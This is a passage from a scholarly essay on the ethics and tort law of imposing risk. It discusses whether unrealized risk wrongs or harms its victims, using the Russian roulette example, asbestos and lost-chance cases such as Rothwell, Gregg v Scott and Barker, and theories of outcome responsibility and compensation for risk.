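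Rahul Kumar's article "Risking and Wronging" (2015) approaches the question from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On one version, people can object to an act in advance because it might harm them, and their objection is stronger if the harm is more likely. Target could reasonably reject a principle that let her housemates play Russian roulette on her for fun. She has this objection before they pull the trigger, and an empty chamber does not show that it was a bad one.

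Hurd could answer that this was only an objection to something that might have wronged Target, and that it lapsed when the gun did not fire. Similarly, if I suspect you of stealing my bicycle and then find it in the shed, I had good grounds for worry, but you did me no wrong. The cases differ, though, because Shooter had already done everything that Target could object to, while you never did anything to my bicycle.

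### The safety condition

Bowen tries to explain Target's right without making it depend on evidence. He starts from the interest theory, which has trouble explaining the right if we look only at what happened. Target was no worse off than if Shooter had stayed out of her room, so it is hard to see how her wellbeing could have given Shooter a duty to stay out.

Bowen therefore revises the theory to account for close possible worlds, which are ways things could easily have gone. Under his Safety Condition, someone has a right that you do something only if, and because, your failing to do it makes her worse off than she would have been in at least one close world. The difference must also be large enough to put you under a duty.

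In Roulette, there are three worlds to compare. In the first, which is the actual one, Shooter plays and no bullet fires. In the second, she plays in the same way and kills Target. In the third, she does not play. On the usual interest theory, we compare the first with the third and find no difference to Target. Bowen also compares the second with the third, because Shooter's game could so easily have ended that way, and finds a difference, since Target dies in the second.

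He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a breath of wind would have knocked the second one off. This is true even if the laws of nature had already determined that no wind would blow. The second ball is unstable because of how it is placed, not because of anyone's ignorance. So even if duties depend on the facts, Hurd still needs to show that facts about what could easily have happened are irrelevant to our duties.

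Bowen gives two reasons for thinking that what could easily have happened is relevant to whether Shooter violated Target's rights. First, if only the actual outcome counted, whether Shooter violated them would be a matter of luck, because it would depend on where the revolver's cylinder stopped. Second, if you ask two people to keep a ball still, the one who puts it in a hole has taken more care than the one who balances it on a cone, even if neither ball moves. Bowen thinks that if Target's life matters enough to give other people duties, those duties should require them to avoid even coming close to killing her.

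He could have revised the definition of harm instead. But then Shooter would have harmed Target, and he does not think being at risk is harmful. He also wants to allow that intentions and knowledge affect which rights people have, but intentions and knowledge do not seem to affect whether one person has harmed another.

The condition deals with Smith's cases fairly well. Even with a hundred thousand revolvers, a slightly different choice of gun and spin of the cylinder would have killed Target, whereas a lot has to go wrong before a toaster kills anyone. Bowen makes a similar point about planes. So much has to go wrong for a plane to crash that a world in which it does is usually not close, so passengers on ordinary flights have no right that the airline keep them off the plane.

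One objection is that the condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a patient with a burst aneurysm will certainly die unless a surgeon operates. The operation leaves her worse off than she would be if a small miracle stopped the bleeding, but she surely has no right that the surgeon leave her alone. Bowen replies that we should count only worlds that the laws of nature allow, and that meeting the condition is in any case not enough to give someone a right. The second point also matters for ordinary risks. A child could easily have run in front of a careful driver, so whether the driver infringed the child's rights must depend on something else, such as how good the reasons for driving are.

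It is harder to decide what to hold fixed. The bullet could easily have ended up under the hammer if what Shooter did includes spinning the cylinder, but not if we consider only what she did after it stopped. Bowen counts the spin, which seems right, since it was part of the game she played on Target. But the man who finds a pistol on the table did nothing to affect whether it was loaded. If its owner never keeps bullets in the house, the pistol fires in no close world, and the Safety Condition implies that the companion had no right against him. Anyone who thinks the companion did have such a right has to appeal to the evidence, as Steigleder does.

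Bowen is unsure whether close worlds matter if we know that they will not come about, and says he would pay little, if anything, to avoid such a danger. This fits Rowe's example of the guardian who knows which ball will come out, but it raises the question of whose knowledge counts. Target's right should not disappear just because another housemate, who stays silent, can see that the chamber is empty. Perhaps only the agent's knowledge matters, because a Shooter who knew that the chamber was empty would not be playing Russian roulette.

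The condition also does not settle how strong the right is, because it compares Target's death with her survival whether Shooter loads one chamber or five. McCarthy's measure can distinguish these cases, because five loaded chambers make the expected harm five times as great. People who accept the no-harm thesis also need a measure of a right's strength, and they can use this one. It works less well with a hundred thousand revolvers, where the expected harm is tiny but Smith thinks severe punishment could still be appropriate.

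### Whether culpability is enough

The remaining question is whether we need a right against risk to describe what happened in Roulette or can simply say that Shooter was culpable but wronged nobody. Hurd's verdict can account for more of McCarthy's evidence than one might expect.

On her view, an agent may be culpable for a risk if the harm it threatens would violate someone's rights. A volunteer who consents to a dose of radiation gives up her right to complain if it makes her ill, so the experimenter is not culpable for exposing her to it. The same approach works for force. If a friend tackles Shooter in the doorway, Shooter may not fight back, because her own culpable behaviour gave him good evidence that she might be about to kill Target. We don't have to suppose in either case that Target or the volunteer has a right against the risk itself.

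The verdict is harder to reconcile with what happens if Target finds out the next day. She would expect an apology, and Shooter would owe it to her rather than to the people across the street. If anyone could forgive Shooter for what she did, it would be Target. But if Shooter breached no duty to Target, then Target can condemn her only as anyone else could, for behaving very badly.

Hurd might say that Target has a special reason for resentment because it was her life that Shooter treated so lightly. That is true but does not seem to be enough. If Shooter had only lain in bed thinking how little she would mind if Target died, Target might be appalled to learn of it and want to move out, but Shooter probably would not have breached a duty to her. In Roulette, Shooter acted on that indifference and came within a turn of the cylinder of killing Target. It is natural to think that Target could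 insist that Shooter not do this, but the no-wrong thesis denies it.

The verdict is therefore consistent but unsatisfactory. Calling it unsatisfactory relies on an intuition about who is entitled to complain, which someone confident that every wrong needs a harm can reject. The verdict is more plausible for the pistol that was never going to be loaded, where there was a danger only relative to the evidence. It also preserves the claim that Shooter would have done Target a far graver wrong if the gun had gone off, which any account of Roulette should keep.

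## What tort law's requirement of damage shows

Courts have to decide who is entitled to complain of other people's carelessness. People who count only actual harm can cite the damage requirement as evidence that ordinary morality is on their side. Their argument runs:

1. Courts allow no claim in negligence for carelessness that injures nobody.
2. This practice reflects a considered moral judgment about what people owe one another.
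3. So nobody owes redress for a risk that never materializes.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion falls short of the no-wrong thesis, because some wrongs may call for no legal redress. B probably can't sue A for failing to turn a pirouette, but A still owed it to him. An American appeals court made a similar distinction when it remarked, in words that Adar and Perry quote, that speeding "is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen Perry.)

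### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that he breached it by behaving carelessly, that she suffered damage, and that his carelessness caused the damage. If a driver looks down at his phone and injures a cyclist, she can prove all of this. If she swerves in time and escapes unhurt, she has no claim, however badly he drove, because she suffered no damage.

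Courts apply this rule even when the danger is serious and lasting. In one of Adar and Perry's examples, a smoker sued a tobacco company because years of smoking had raised her risk of lung cancer. The Supreme Court of Oregon ruled against her, holding that the threat of future illness was not an actual loss. The French and German civil codes also make harm a key element of liability for fault. So the first premise is true, although courts disagree about what counts as damage.

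### Scars without symptoms

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, faced that question in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co Ltd* (2007). The claimants had breathed in asbestos at work and developed pleural plaques, which are fibrous thickenings of the membrane around the lungs. Plaques rarely cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse. But they show that the body contains asbestos fibres, which can cause fatal diseases such as the cancer mesothelioma. The claimants were anxious about this risk, and one became clinically depressed.

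According to the Law Gazette's *Issue of principle*, which reports an earlier stage of the case, both sides accepted that the plaques alone were not enough for a claim. The claimants argued that the plaques, the risk of cancer and the anxiety were enough together, but the Lords unanimously disagreed. *Johnston v NEI* (Oliphant, 2007) quotes Robert Stevens's summary that neither the risk nor the anxiety is an actionable injury, and that adding several such things together does not produce one. The depressed man also lost, because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would become ill in this way.

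In the UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018), Lady Black quotes Lord Hoffmann's definition of damage as an "abstract concept of being worse off, physically or economically", enough that compensation is appropriate. A change in the body is therefore not always damage. A successful operation changes the body for the better, and the plaques made no noticeable difference to anyone's health.

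She contrasts the plaques with the injuries in *Cartledge v E Jopling & Sons Ltd* (1963). Steel dressers had inhaled silica, which scarred their lungs. They had no symptoms and did not know about the scars, but the scars had reduced their lung capacity and made them more vulnerable to tuberculosis and bronchitis. The Lords held that they had suffered damage. So the *Rothwell* claimants lost because their lungs worked as well as before and the asbestos, rather than the plaques, endangered them, not merely because they felt well.

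This is good legal support for the no-harm thesis. Judges who defined damage as being worse off decided that a risk of cancer was not damage. But they also decided that anxiety was not damage, even though a man who lies awake worrying about cancer is worse off than he was. His anxiety is a harm that has materialized, so even people who count only actual harm want to count it. Courts evidently screen out some real harms, so we cannot infer from their decisions alone that risk is not one of them.

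The US Supreme Court's decision in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997) raises the same difficulty. Michael Buckley was a pipe fitter whose employer, a railway company, admitted negligently exposing him to asbestos for three years. He had no signs of illness, but he feared cancer and wanted the company to pay for regular medical checks. According to Adar and Perry, he lost on both points because his fear did not meet the court's requirement of a physical impact and he could not recover the cost of the checks without symptoms. But paying for the checks would leave him poorer even if he never fell ill.

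### A reduced chance of survival

In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Statistics suggested that the delay had cut his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 per cent. Since he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, he could not prove that the delay had deprived him of a cure. He therefore also claimed for the reduction in his chances, but the House of Lords rejected that claim by three votes to two.

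Lord Hoffmann's main reason was close to Stephen Perry's argument from knowledge. He held that Gregg's illness, like the injured hip in *Hotson*, had a determinate cause, even though medical science could not identify it. Its course was not random. In his words, "What we lack is knowledge". Courts deal with that lack by requiring claimants to prove their case, so they should not treat it as something the patient has lost.

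Hoffmann had to explain why courts sometimes award damages for lost chances. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman received damages because the organizer of a beauty competition wrongly deprived her of a chance to win. Part of the explanation may be that the result depended on what other people decided, and courts treat human decisions as free. Hoffmann also observed that most such cases involve money, and that the chance in them is like a lottery ticket. This second point seems right, because if I burn your ticket before the draw, I have cost you its price even if your number was not going to come up. But Target had no similar asset that lost value while Shooter was aiming at her.

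Lord Nicholls dissented. He thought it irrational that a patient with a 55 per cent chance of recovery could claim when a patient with a 45 per cent chance could not, since both had lost something of value. He said the doctor's duty to the second patient would be "hollow" if that patient could never claim.

Baroness Hale voted against Gregg without relying on determinism. She thought there must be cases in which the outcome is still undetermined when the doctor's negligence takes away the chance of a good one. She was more worried about the effect on other claims. If patients could choose whether to sue for the injury or for the lost chance of avoiding it, a negligent doctor would almost always have to pay something. Suppose the damages for losing a leg are £100,000. A patient who had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the leg would sue for the leg and get the full amount, while one who had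 a 20 per cent chance would sue for the chance and get £20,000.

Hale also distinguished a wide version of Gregg's argument from a narrow one. On the wide version, anyone who negligently increased another person's risk, for example by exposing them to asbestos or cigarette smoke, would be liable before any harm occurred. The narrow version would apply only if the negligence had also caused some change in that person's body. Because Gregg was still alive at the time of the decision and had done better than expected at each stage, Hale doubted whether anyone could say that the delay had reduced his chances.

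Courts do award damages for risk once a claimant has proved an injury. Suppose an employer's negligence crushes a worker's hand, leaving a 20 per cent chance of arthritis that would cost him £50,000. A court can add £10,000 to his damages for this risk, even though he may never develop arthritis. A worker with the same risk but no injury gets nothing. The predictor thesis accounts well for the £10,000, because the court has to settle the claim now and so compensates for the risk as an estimate of future harm. The thesis does not explain why the uninjured worker gets nothing, because the estimate is just as good in his case.

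### Whether Barker made risk the damage

A single fibre of asbestos may be enough to start mesothelioma, so a man who worked with asbestos for three employers cannot show whose fibre made him ill. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords made an exception for such cases and allowed him to sue any employer who had wrongfully exposed him. Each was liable for his whole loss.

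*Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a House of Lords case, tested the limits of this exception. A contributor to the ODG archive, a record of lawyers' emails, explains that Barker had been self-employed for part of the time and had not taken reasonable care to protect himself, so he might have caused his own illness. CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* reports that the Lords held by four to one that each employer should pay damages only in proportion to its contribution.

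To justify dividing the damages, the majority had to say what damage each employer had done to the victim. According to BIICL, an institute for comparative law, they held that this damage was the creation of a material risk of mesothelioma. Unlike the disease, a risk can be split between employers. Lord Rodger dissented, insisting that *Fairchild* was about contributing to the disease itself.

The majority treated risk as the damage, but only in a restricted sense. Kramer (2006) points out that, under Lord Hoffmann's speech in *Barker v Corus*, the victim still had to have developed mesothelioma. If two men worked side by side for thirty years and breathed the same dust, only the one who falls ill can sue, and his damages are a share of the loss the illness causes him. If the risk were damage in its own right, both could have sued as soon as they breathed in the dust. The risk alone doesn't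 give either man a claim, but it determines how much each employer pays if one of them falls ill.

Parliament reversed the division of damages for mesothelioma later that year, in section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. Suppose a victim's loss is £200,000 and three employers created 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the risk, but the first has gone out of business without insurance. Under *Barker* the victim would get £100,000 from the other two. Under the Act he can recover the full £200,000 from either of them, and that employer can then seek contributions from the rest. This is hard to describe as payment for a risk, because an employer who created a fifth of the risk may have to pay for the entire disease.

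### Claims without loss

The rule in negligence is not typical of private law. Adar and Perry list many torts that don't require proof of material harm, including trespass, battery, false imprisonment, libel and breach of privacy. The same is true of breach of contract and breach of trust. If someone walks across your lawn without permission and leaves no mark, you can sue him and receive a token sum, known as nominal damages. In a 1994 article that Adar and Perry quote, Hurd herself accepted that moral wrongdoing does not require harm.

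These torts refute the claim that courts never recognize a wrong without a loss, but they do not show that imposing a risk is a wrong. The trespasser violated your right to keep people off your land as soon as he stepped onto it, so the wrong was already complete. To extend this reasoning to Roulette, we would have to show that Target has a comparable right not to be put in danger.

But they do make the second premise harder to believe. If Shooter had tapped the sleeping Target on the shoulder with the barrel of the gun, Target could have sued for battery, which covers unwanted touching. Shooter instead pulled the trigger and never touched her, so she cannot sue for battery. She cannot sue for assault either, because assault requires the victim to expect an attack and she was asleep. It would be bizarre to conclude that, in our considered moral judgment, the tap calls for redress and the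 pull of the trigger does not. The difference has more to do with history than with moral judgment. According to Adar and Perry, most torts that require no harm developed from the old writ of trespass, while negligence grew out of nineteenth-century cases in which carelessness had already injured someone.

Courts can also act before any harm has occurred. If a factory is about to release poison into a stream that runs through a neighbour's farm, a court may grant an injunction to stop it. The predictor thesis easily explains this, because the court acts on the expectation that the poison will damage the farm. The farmer may be enforcing her right against that damage in advance, without having a further right against the risk. Adar and Perry say that under existing negligence law, Buckley could not even have obtained an injunction to stop his employer from exposing him to asbestos.

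Awards for medical monitoring come closer to paying for a risk. Courts in California and New Jersey have allowed people exposed to dangerous substances to recover the cost of medical checks in some circumstances. The Oregon court that dismissed the smoker's claim refused to allow this, because her loss was purely financial. But a court can make such an award without treating the exposure itself as damage. The award covers the cost of the checks, which are worth paying for because they may catch a disease early. However great the danger, if no test could detect it and no treatment could reduce it, there would be no monitoring costs to recover.

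Criminal law responds to risk more directly than tort law does. Shooter could be guilty of an offence like New York's reckless endangerment even though the gun did not fire. People who think she was culpable but wronged nobody can welcome this, since on their view the state is punishing her for her culpability. But anyone who cites the law as a record of moral judgments has to include these offences, and the full record doesn't support the view that only actual harm matters.

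### Practical reasons for the requirement

Judges often defend the damage requirement on practical grounds. In *Rothwell*, Lord Hope accepted that "in strict legal theory" a careless person does wrong by causing any demonstrable injury, however slight, but he thought courts should not hear claims about the smallest cuts and bruises, because the legal costs would be out of all proportion to the injuries. His reasoning was about injuries, but it applies even more strongly to risks, because there are so many more of them. An American court asked whether a pedestrian has a claim against every driver who might hit him. If he did, a driver who ran a red light at a busy crossing could face two hundred claims even if he hit no one.

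Courts also normally assess damages once and for all. Suppose a worker exposed to asbestos has a 5 per cent chance of a disease that would cost him £200,000. If he could sue for the risk, he might receive £10,000 now and then be unable to sue again if he fell ill. Hale saw this as a difficulty for the wide version of Gregg's argument. Courts would have to wait and see what happened before they could value the loss sensibly, which is roughly what they do now.

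Time limits give another reason not to count risk as damage, and this one favours the people at risk. The steel dressers in *Cartledge* lost because they sued too late. Their lawyers argued that a man has no actionable injury until he knows of his disease, but the Lords held that the time for claiming had started to run when the men suffered damage, before they knew they were ill. If the risk itself had counted as damage, time might have started to run even earlier, when they first breathed in the dust. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so under such a rule a worker could lose his claim before he fell ill, unless Parliament changed the time limits too.

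These reasons don't imply that an unrealized risk wrongs no one. They would still apply if every careless driver owed something to everyone he endangered, since a court might still refuse to enforce such small debts. Someone who relies on the second premise has to show that judges would keep the damage requirement even if claims cost nothing to bring and risks were easy to measure.

The judgments do not show this. Hale wrote that she rejected claims for lost chances of recovery "not without regret", and Hoffmann thought that Parliament should decide on so large a change, given its consequences for insurers and the National Health Service. *Rothwell* ended a settled practice of twenty years, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*. In *Implications of Tort Law decisions*, Neuberger (2017), then President of the UK Supreme Court, cites the legal scholar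 Jane Stapleton's view that the reasoning in tort judgments is often so obscure that it is hard to extract coherent principles from it, and he does not find this surprising.

### A duty not to injure

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American tort theorists, offer a principled reason for requiring damage. According to Adar and Perry, Goldberg and Zipursky argue in "Unrealized Torts" (2002) that the materialization of risk is central to tort law, and in later work they describe torts as breaches of duties not to injure people. The duty in negligence is then best understood as a duty not to injure others through carelessness. The driver with the phone breaches it if he hits the cyclist. If she swerves in time, he has behaved badly but has not breached his duty to her.

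This explains the difference between negligence and battery better than the practical reasons do. Each tort forbids something different, and a claimant can sue once the defendant has done it. Touching someone is enough for battery, but negligence requires an injury. Libel works similarly. If I write a letter to your employer full of lies about you and leave it in a drawer, you have no claim because I have not yet told anyone the lies, not because such claims would be too expensive to hear.

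Goldberg and Zipursky can also explain awards for medical monitoring without treating risk as an injury. People generally have no legal duty to rescue strangers, but there is an exception for those who created the danger. If I dig a pit and you fall into it, I have to help you. Goldberg and Zipursky suggest that a company that exposes people to asbestos may similarly have to help them avoid disease, or pay for medical checks that would do so.

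Their account is the most plausible defence of the damage requirement, but it identifies only the duties tort law contains, which may not be all the duties people have. Suppose I post the letter to your employer and it gets lost in the mail. I have not libelled you, because nobody read it. But if you find out, you can reasonably expect an apology from me, as Target could from Shooter. I seem to have had a second duty, not to try to ruin your reputation, which libel law does not enforce. Shooter may likewise owe Target one duty not to injure her and another not to endanger her, even if negligence law contains only the first.

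### Negligence without harm

Adar and Perry think that negligence law already contains the second duty, and that the damage requirement contradicts it. Their argument for this is:

1. The duty of care is owed to particular people, who have a corresponding right to reasonable care.
2. A person breaches this duty by behaving carelessly, and he has to do that before his carelessness can cause any damage.
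3. So he violates the right whether or not any damage follows.
4. Someone whose legal right has been violated should have some legal remedy.
5. The damage requirement denies her any remedy unless damage follows.

They deny that there is a simple duty not to injure. A driver who does everything right but hits a child who runs into the road is not liable in negligence. They argue that courts have required him only to keep the risk he imposes on others to a reasonable level.

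Goldberg and Zipursky's account can accommodate the careful driver, because he did not injure the child through carelessness. A harder case for them is the driver who looks at his phone at eight o'clock and hits the cyclist five seconds later. The usual list of elements suggests that he had already breached his duty to her at eight, so they need to explain why her right to a remedy should depend on the next five seconds. They could answer that at eight he had only begun to breach it. Similarly, someone who poisons a man on Monday has done everything necessary to kill him, but she has not killed him until he dies on Friday. On this view, the driver's carelessness becomes a breach of the duty only when it injures the cyclist. This makes "breach of duty" a misleading name for the second element of negligence, but it removes the contradiction.

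Some lawyers avoid the first step by denying that the duty is owed to particular people. In the New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), Judge Andrews wrote in dissent that everyone owes society a duty to take care. Adar and Perry reply that a public duty is still a duty, so the law should respond when someone breaches it. But the response could come from prosecutors and regulators, and the law could consistently reserve private claims for people who had suffered damage. The endangered cyclist would then have no special complaint, which suits people who accept the no-wrong thesis but think Shooter broke a duty owed to no one in particular.

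Adar and Perry also consider removing the duty instead of the damage requirement. Drivers would then be free to be careless as long as they paid for any injuries. Adar and Perry find this hard to accept because courts sometimes punish reckless behaviour with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. It would be odd to punish recklessness if people were free to be reckless as long as they paid for the harm. But Hurd could reply that these awards punish culpability, and in negligence courts make them only after someone has been injured.

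Their moral case for reform does not depend on this dispute about legal structure. They argue that someone who creates an unreasonable risk wrongs the people he endangers, even if they never learn of the danger, because he takes more freedom than he is entitled to and leaves them with less safety than they deserve. The tort theorist Ernest Weinrib objects that only an injury singles out one of the people in danger as the victim of the wrong. Adar and Perry answer that the duty of care already identifies the victims, though there may be many, because it connects the careless person to each person to whom he owed care. That seems right about Roulette, where we can identify whom Shooter endangered without anyone being shot.

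They defend this conclusion without claiming that risk is a harm. They call the idea that exposure to risk can by itself make a person worse off "highly dubious", so they reject the no-wrong thesis but not the no-harm thesis. For the same reason, they do not think courts should compensate people for losses they have not suffered. The remedies they discuss include injunctions, nominal and punitive damages, and making the careless person give up what he gained by his carelessness. They also consider damages based on the size of the risk, which would be harder to distinguish from compensation.

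Nominal damages would suit Target best. She lost nothing, so a large payment would make no sense, but a court could award her a token sum to recognize that Shooter violated her right. Whether courts should hear such cases depends partly on how many there would be and how much they would cost. Those concerns are good reasons to turn away the two hundred people at the crossing, but they have little to do with whether Shooter wronged Target.

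## Luck, responsibility for outcomes, and liability for risk

A court that awarded Target a token sum would still treat Shooter far more gently than someone who played the same game and killed her housemate. People who are merely careless can face a similar gap in treatment. In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, Waldron (1995) imagines two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each look away from the road for a moment on the same morning to see the bargains in a shoe shop window. Fortune finishes his journey without incident. Fate fails to notice that the traffic ahead has slowed and hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who breaks his back and will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, which is modest for such an injury but enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

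The example suggests an objection to any morality on which only actual harm gives rise to debts:

1. Fate and Fortune were equally careless.
2. They differ only because the traffic slowed in front of Fate, which neither of them controlled.
3. What people owe should not depend on events outside their control.
4. So Fate and Fortune should owe the same.

According to *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007), Waldron and Christopher Schroeder are among the scholars who condemn tort law as morally arbitrary because it is so sensitive to luck. In *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (2006), Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann also question its fairness and note that many egalitarians distinguish between burdens that result from informed choice and those that result from fate.

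Luck might affect how much we should blame Fate, or how much he should pay. Keating (2006) separates these two questions in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*. He quotes Thomas Nagel's example of a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for a child's death if the child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, but he will blame himself only slightly if no child appears. People who count only actual harm can still say that he is equally culpable either way, since culpability does not depend on results.

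They need to explain the debt. Fate's lapse was very ordinary. Keating cites a 1970 American government study reporting that "good" drivers in Washington, those without an accident in the previous five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. As Keating remarks in *Negligent Wrongs*, we do not blame people much for lapses that turn out to be harmless. A $5 million penalty for glancing at some shoes would be grossly disproportionate, so if Fate owes the money, it must be for some other reason.

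### Owning the result

Stephen Perry's answer is that Fate is responsible for Hurt's injury, whether or not he deserves much blame for it. He calls this outcome responsibility. Postema, in *Search for an Explanatory Theory of Torts*, explains that on Perry's account a person is outcome-responsible for a result if and only if she meets three conditions:

1. What she did helped to cause the result.
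2. She had the capacities she needed to foresee that it might happen.
3. She had the ability and the opportunity to avoid it, on the basis of what she could have foreseen.

Fate meets all three conditions, even if he never thought about a collision, because Perry requires only the capacity to foresee the result. Libertarian theories of liability require only the first condition, so under them a driver would be responsible for a crash that he caused by having his first epileptic seizure. Perry would not hold him responsible. Perry's test depends on what the particular person was able to foresee, while legal negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. An unusually slow-witted driver might therefore be liable in law without being outcome-responsible.

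Postema describes this kind of responsibility as "ownership" of losses. It attaches to results because it concerns who should bear a loss that has already happened. It also gives Fate a reason to act that other people do not have. A stranger may have reason to help Hurt because Hurt is in need, but Fate also has reason to help because he injured him.

People often accept debts like this without accepting blame. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) describes Ed, a builder who contracts to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed does everything sensibly, but strikes, accidents and bad weather delay the work. He owes the college an explanation and an apology, and he may have to accept a smaller fee, though he did nothing wrong. Adams says Ed owns the risks of his decisions, much as an investor owns the risks of an investment, and so owns any bad result.

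Unlike Ed, Fate did not sign a contract, but Adams thinks that people can also take on responsibility by doing something dangerous, such as driving, in a society where everyone knows that drivers answer for accidents. Other people have to put up with the risks we impose on them, and he suggests that our readiness to bear some of the cost when things go wrong helps make this tolerable. Fate has less to complain about than Ed, because Fate was also at fault.

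### Why only Fate pays

Outcome responsibility explains why Fortune owes Hurt nothing. Fortune did not contribute to the injury, and his own lapse left no loss for anybody to bear. The third premise of the objection is also doubtful when we apply it to debts. Suppose two neighbours each borrow a ladder and carelessly leave it in the front garden overnight, and a thief takes one of the ladders. The neighbour who borrowed it has to replace it, while the other returns his. They were equally careless, and only the thief's choice separates them, but few people would call the difference in what they owe unfair.

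But outcome responsibility alone does not explain why Fate should bear the loss instead of Hurt. Hurt also helped to cause the collision by being there. He could have foreseen that someone might hit him, and he could have taken the train. Perry accepts that both parties to an accident are often outcome-responsible, so he adds a second stage. Among those responsible for the loss, we look for someone who was at fault or who imposed the risk on the victim, which in this case is Fate. Perry therefore needs fault or risk to choose between Fate and Hurt, and the outcome to choose between Fate and Fortune.

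Fate might ask why he should not share the bill with Fortune. In *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, Perry (1992) seeks a principle that holds only between an injurer and the person she injured, and Fortune has no more connection to Hurt than any other careless driver in the city. Thomson takes a similar view of the two careless shooters in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), who both fired in the direction of a third man. According to *Causation and Liability*, she thinks that if Tice was responsible for the damage, fairness requires that he alone be liable, though both men acted badly and may be equally blameworthy.

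This seems right about who owes Hurt something. It would be strange if Fate, visiting Hurt in hospital, felt no more obliged to him than Fortune did on reading about the crash in a newspaper. But Fate's greater obligation does not show that anyone should be ruined for glancing at a shop window. Keating thinks the law should be concerned about luck only when it exposes people unnecessarily to crushing blows, and insurance can prevent those even though the debt was Fate's.

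None of this supports the no-wrong thesis. Even if Fortune owes no money because he caused no loss, he may still have wronged the cyclist beside him by taking his eyes off the road.

### Paying for the risk instead

McCarthy thinks liability is fundamentally liability for imposing risk. In *Liability and Risk* (McCarthy 1996), he argues that whether one person is liable to another, and for how much, depends largely on whether he has imposed a risk on her. McCarthy combines this view with the right against risk that he defended in his 1997 article. He holds that, very roughly, whoever infringes a right owes compensation to the person who has it, so Fortune owes something to the people he endangered.

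That looks absurd, because hardly anyone pays for a risk that comes to nothing. McCarthy's reply is that there is more than one way to compensate someone for a risk. Suppose I expose you to a 10 per cent risk of losing $100. He describes two rules:

- *Direct payment.* I pay you $10 at once. If you are risk neutral about money, so that you value a one-in-ten chance of $100 at exactly $10, your prospects are now as good as they were before.
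- *Natural lottery.* I pay you $100 if you suffer the loss, and nothing otherwise.

Under the second rule, I cover your loss if it occurs. You are no worse off whether or not it does, so McCarthy concludes that the guarantee fully compensates you for the risk from the start. It also costs me $10 on average, because I have a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $100.

The natural lottery is usually much easier to run. If the risk were one in ten thousand, the direct payment rule would require ten thousand times as many payments in the long run. Someone would also have to work out who had endangered whom and how large each risk was. Under the natural lottery, we need to know only who suffered harm and who caused it. McCarthy particularly likes that the guarantee compensates people fully whatever the probability was. He therefore thinks this rule should govern most risks.

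In practice the natural lottery looks just like ordinary negligence law, because the careless person pays only if he injures somebody. The damage requirement therefore fits McCarthy's theory as well as it fits Perry's. Suppose two insurers sell identical fire policies to two families, and one family's house burns down. Only one insurer pays a claim, although both took on the same liability. Similarly, suppose that looking into the shop window carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $5 million injury. On McCarthy's theory, Fate and Fortune each owed the people around them a guarantee worth $500. Only Fate had to pay out on it, but we cannot infer from this that Fortune had no obligation.

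But this does little to help Fate, who is still bankrupt. Although he and Fortune had the same liability beforehand, they end up paying very different amounts. McCarthy makes a similar proposal about punishment. If failed attempts at a crime receive a mild punishment and successful ones a severe punishment, people who make equally serious attempts face the same expected punishment. Someone who thinks that equally careless people should bear equal burdens may reply that luck still decides who bears the larger one, even if everyone faces the same odds.

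Under direct payment, the two drivers, Fate and Fortune, would each pay the same amount, $500, divided among everyone they had endangered. But Hurt would receive at most $500 for a broken back, so the victim would bear the bad luck instead of the injurer.

### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose I expose you to the same risk of losing $100, but I have only $40. If the loss occurs, I can pay you at most $40, so my guarantee is worth a tenth of that, or $4. Full compensation for the risk would be $10, so you are still $6 short.

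McCarthy says the guarantee fully compensates you only if the person who gave it is certain to honour it, and he admits that people who impose risks are not certain to do so. He points out that they can also fail to make a direct payment. But direct payment is less likely to fail here, because someone with $40 can easily hand over $10. McCarthy favours whichever rule comes closest to compensating people fully while keeping costs low, so he has reason to prefer direct payment from people with little money, or else to require them to insure. If an insurer charged me $10 and promised to pay you $100, you would be fully covered again.

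Laws that require drivers to carry insurance fit McCarthy's account well, but Perry can explain them too, since they ensure that people can pay for the injuries they cause. The theories differ on a driver with $40 and no insurance who endangers you but does not hurt you. He still owes you something worth $6 on McCarthy's account, but no compensation on Perry's. Courts do not collect the $6, which fits Perry's theory better, although McCarthy could say that collecting such small sums would cost more than they are worth.

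A guarantee is also worth less if the victim may be unable to prove who caused the loss. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a company that carelessly exposes people to a chemical and raises their risk of cancer from 10 to 15 per cent. If it exposes a thousand people, we should expect 150 cancers, 50 of them caused by the chemical. Nobody who falls ill can show that the chemical was probably the cause, since the odds are two to one against it. Under the usual standard of proof, the company's guarantee is worthless to all thousand people.

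For such cases McCarthy has a third rule, risk proportionality, under which an injurer pays a victim in proportion to the injurer's share of the total risk. The company would pay each of the 150 a third of their loss, which comes to the same total as paying fifty of them in full. The House of Lords divided damages in much the same way in *Barker*.

### Incurable Cancer

Money cannot repair every loss, however rich the injurer is. In McCarthy's case of Incurable Cancer, scientists conducting an experiment accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of developing an incurable cancer. For some time nobody will know whether she will get it. She will probably have a long and happy life if she does not, but almost certainly a much shorter one if she does.

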